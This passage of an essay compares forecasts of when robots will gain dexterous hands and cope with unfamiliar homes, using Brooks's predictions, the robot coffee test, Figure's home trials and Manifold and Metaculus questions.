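Binder thinks simple hands can do a lot, and points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks that have no sense of touch. Replying to a reader who raised a similar objection, Brooks notes that people without arms can't do factory jobs unless somebody restructures the jobs. These positions are compatible, since simple grippers may be good enough in a factory designed for them but not in a workplace designed for hands. Lack of dexterity would then hold robots back mostly at existing sites, and whether to blame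 the task or the place would be partly a matter of definition. Tesla's trouble with its first Model 3 line suggests that even a purpose-built factory doesn't always remove the difficulty.

The best evidence against Brooks comes from tests he had cited himself. In September 2025 his colleague Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of everyday tasks, such as opening a door with a round knob. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots beat the test within months. But beating a test can mean succeeding once on camera. Physical Intelligence's demonstrations with a key and other objects succeeded only about 52% of the time on average. Brooks also acknowledges that language models became fluent without the experience of the physical world that researchers had expected them to need. Robots might likewise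 manage while relying less on touch than people do.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reviews predictions from 2018 that give hands and homes separate dates.

| Development | Brooks's prediction |
|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 ("I hope!") |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home | Not before 2026 |
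| The same robot as an expensive product | Not before 2030 |
| The same robot as an affordable product | Not before 2035 |

Brooks treats unfamiliar places as a separate problem from robot hands and predicts similar dates for both. He notes that four-year-olds can open doors with handles they have never seen, in a house they have just entered. In a newer prediction, he expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

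In July, Brooks (2026) wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were in real danger because nobody had shown such a robot even in a laboratory. He compared the homes in companies' videos to film sets. Figure's test in 30 rented homes two months later partly answers this criticism. But 44% of the attempts failed, and the test covered three chores without measuring whether a robot could manage steps and narrow passages.

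A prediction of "not before 2030" is hard to prove too optimistic, because it would be correct whether the robot arrived in 2031 or in 2090.

### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

*The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) reports that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in 2007 that robots would never be able to make a cup of coffee. The test named after this remark requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, identify the tools and ingredients, and make coffee.

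On the prediction site Manifold, people bet play money on whether a robot will pass before 2029. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a harder question about unfamiliar kitchens, *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, which specifies "an arbitrary kitchen". But another Metaculus question, *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?*, is about work that fits on a table.

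| Question | Forecast | When | Number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee test before 2029 | 56% | November 2025 | About 18 |
| Coffee test before 2029 | 73% | May 2026 | About 22 |
| Competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen before 2030 | 26% | Mid-2025 | 302 |
| As good as a kindergartner at building with LEGO | Median of 18 September 2026 | End of 2024 | 214 |

So few people were betting on the coffee test that one or two of them could have caused much of the rise from 56% to the 73% Manifold showed in May.

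The forecasts of 73% for coffee and 26% for cooking differ partly because the tasks have different standards of success. A competent cook has to succeed regularly at many dishes. The coffee question requires only credible documentation that a robot passed, so a company could try many houses and publish its best attempt. That would show little about reliability, as with Figure's robots, which succeeded at least once in every home.

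Making coffee takes little dexterity compared with fitting a wire harness, so the coffee test mainly measures whether a robot's skills transfer to an unfamiliar kitchen. A failure would still be ambiguous without a second trial in a kitchen where the robot has trained. The test also doesn't require an old house, so a pass in a new flat with a capsule machine would count the same as a pass in a farmhouse with a gas stove and a sticking door.

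Table-top tests measure task difficulty more directly. One of Metaculus's questions about general AI requires a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. The robot doesn't have to deal with stairs or old doors, so a failure would probably be due to its hands or its planning. But the question also requires success at several tests that don't involve robots, so its forecast date doesn't show when people expect a robot to assemble the model.

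If a robot could reliably assemble the car but couldn't make coffee in most unfamiliar homes, unfamiliar places would look like the larger obstacle, because making coffee is the easier job. Success with coffee first would be weaker evidence for the opposite view, since we would expect robots to manage the easier job first anyway.

Forecasters seem to have expected table-top skill to come first. In mid-2025, bets on Manifold's *In what year will a robot be created* implied an average date of July 2030 for the coffee test, with a 71% chance by the end of that year. The average date is almost four years after the median date for LEGO. But the forecasts come from different groups at different times, and some of the LEGO forecasts were probably out of date, because their range started in June 2024, about six months before the snapshot of them was taken.

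Other forecasting questions test neither explanation. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 18% chance that Tesla would be able to mass-produce humanoid robots by the end of 2027, and a 42% chance that a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video would be sold for under $20,000 before 2030. Both could happen even if the robots worked only in tidy new warehouses.

Expert surveys of AI timelines don't always cover physical work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median date for AI outperforming 90th-percentile professionals was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The question covered only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so these dates aren't forecasts about robots.

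### Where the forecasts disagree before 2030

The forecasters have not set out their disagreements as a common list of tests, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Observation by 2030 | Davidson and Hadshar, and Binder | Narayanan and Kapoor | Brooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of robots in the world doubles within two years | Expected once AI can do most mental work | Unlikely | Unlikely |
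| A new car plant does final assembly with almost no people | Expected within a few years of AGI | Possible, but rare | Unlikely with humanoids |
| Robots with jointed fingers do profitable factory work that depends on touch | Not necessary | Possible | No |
| One model of robot makes coffee in 90 of 100 randomly chosen homes | Not necessary | Possible in a test, but few homes would own one | Very unlikely |
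| Start-ups automate old buildings sooner than established firms automate new ones | No clear prediction | Yes | No clear prediction |

The first two observations can support the fast-growth view more easily than they can refute it. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, Binder would expect a six-year doubling time for robots. If AI can do nearly all office work by then and robots still take six years to double, that would count heavily against the theory, unless AGI arrived too recently for factories to have responded.

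The coffee result would count most heavily against Brooks and the idea that irregular homes will keep robots out for decades. The organisers could also test the effect of age by choosing homes so that half were built before 1919 and half after 2010.

The car plant would be most informative about existing sites if the same company also owned older plants. Binder's "few years of diffusion" implies that the older plants would follow by the early 2030s. Many would still have people on the line in 2050 on Brooks's time scale for hardware.
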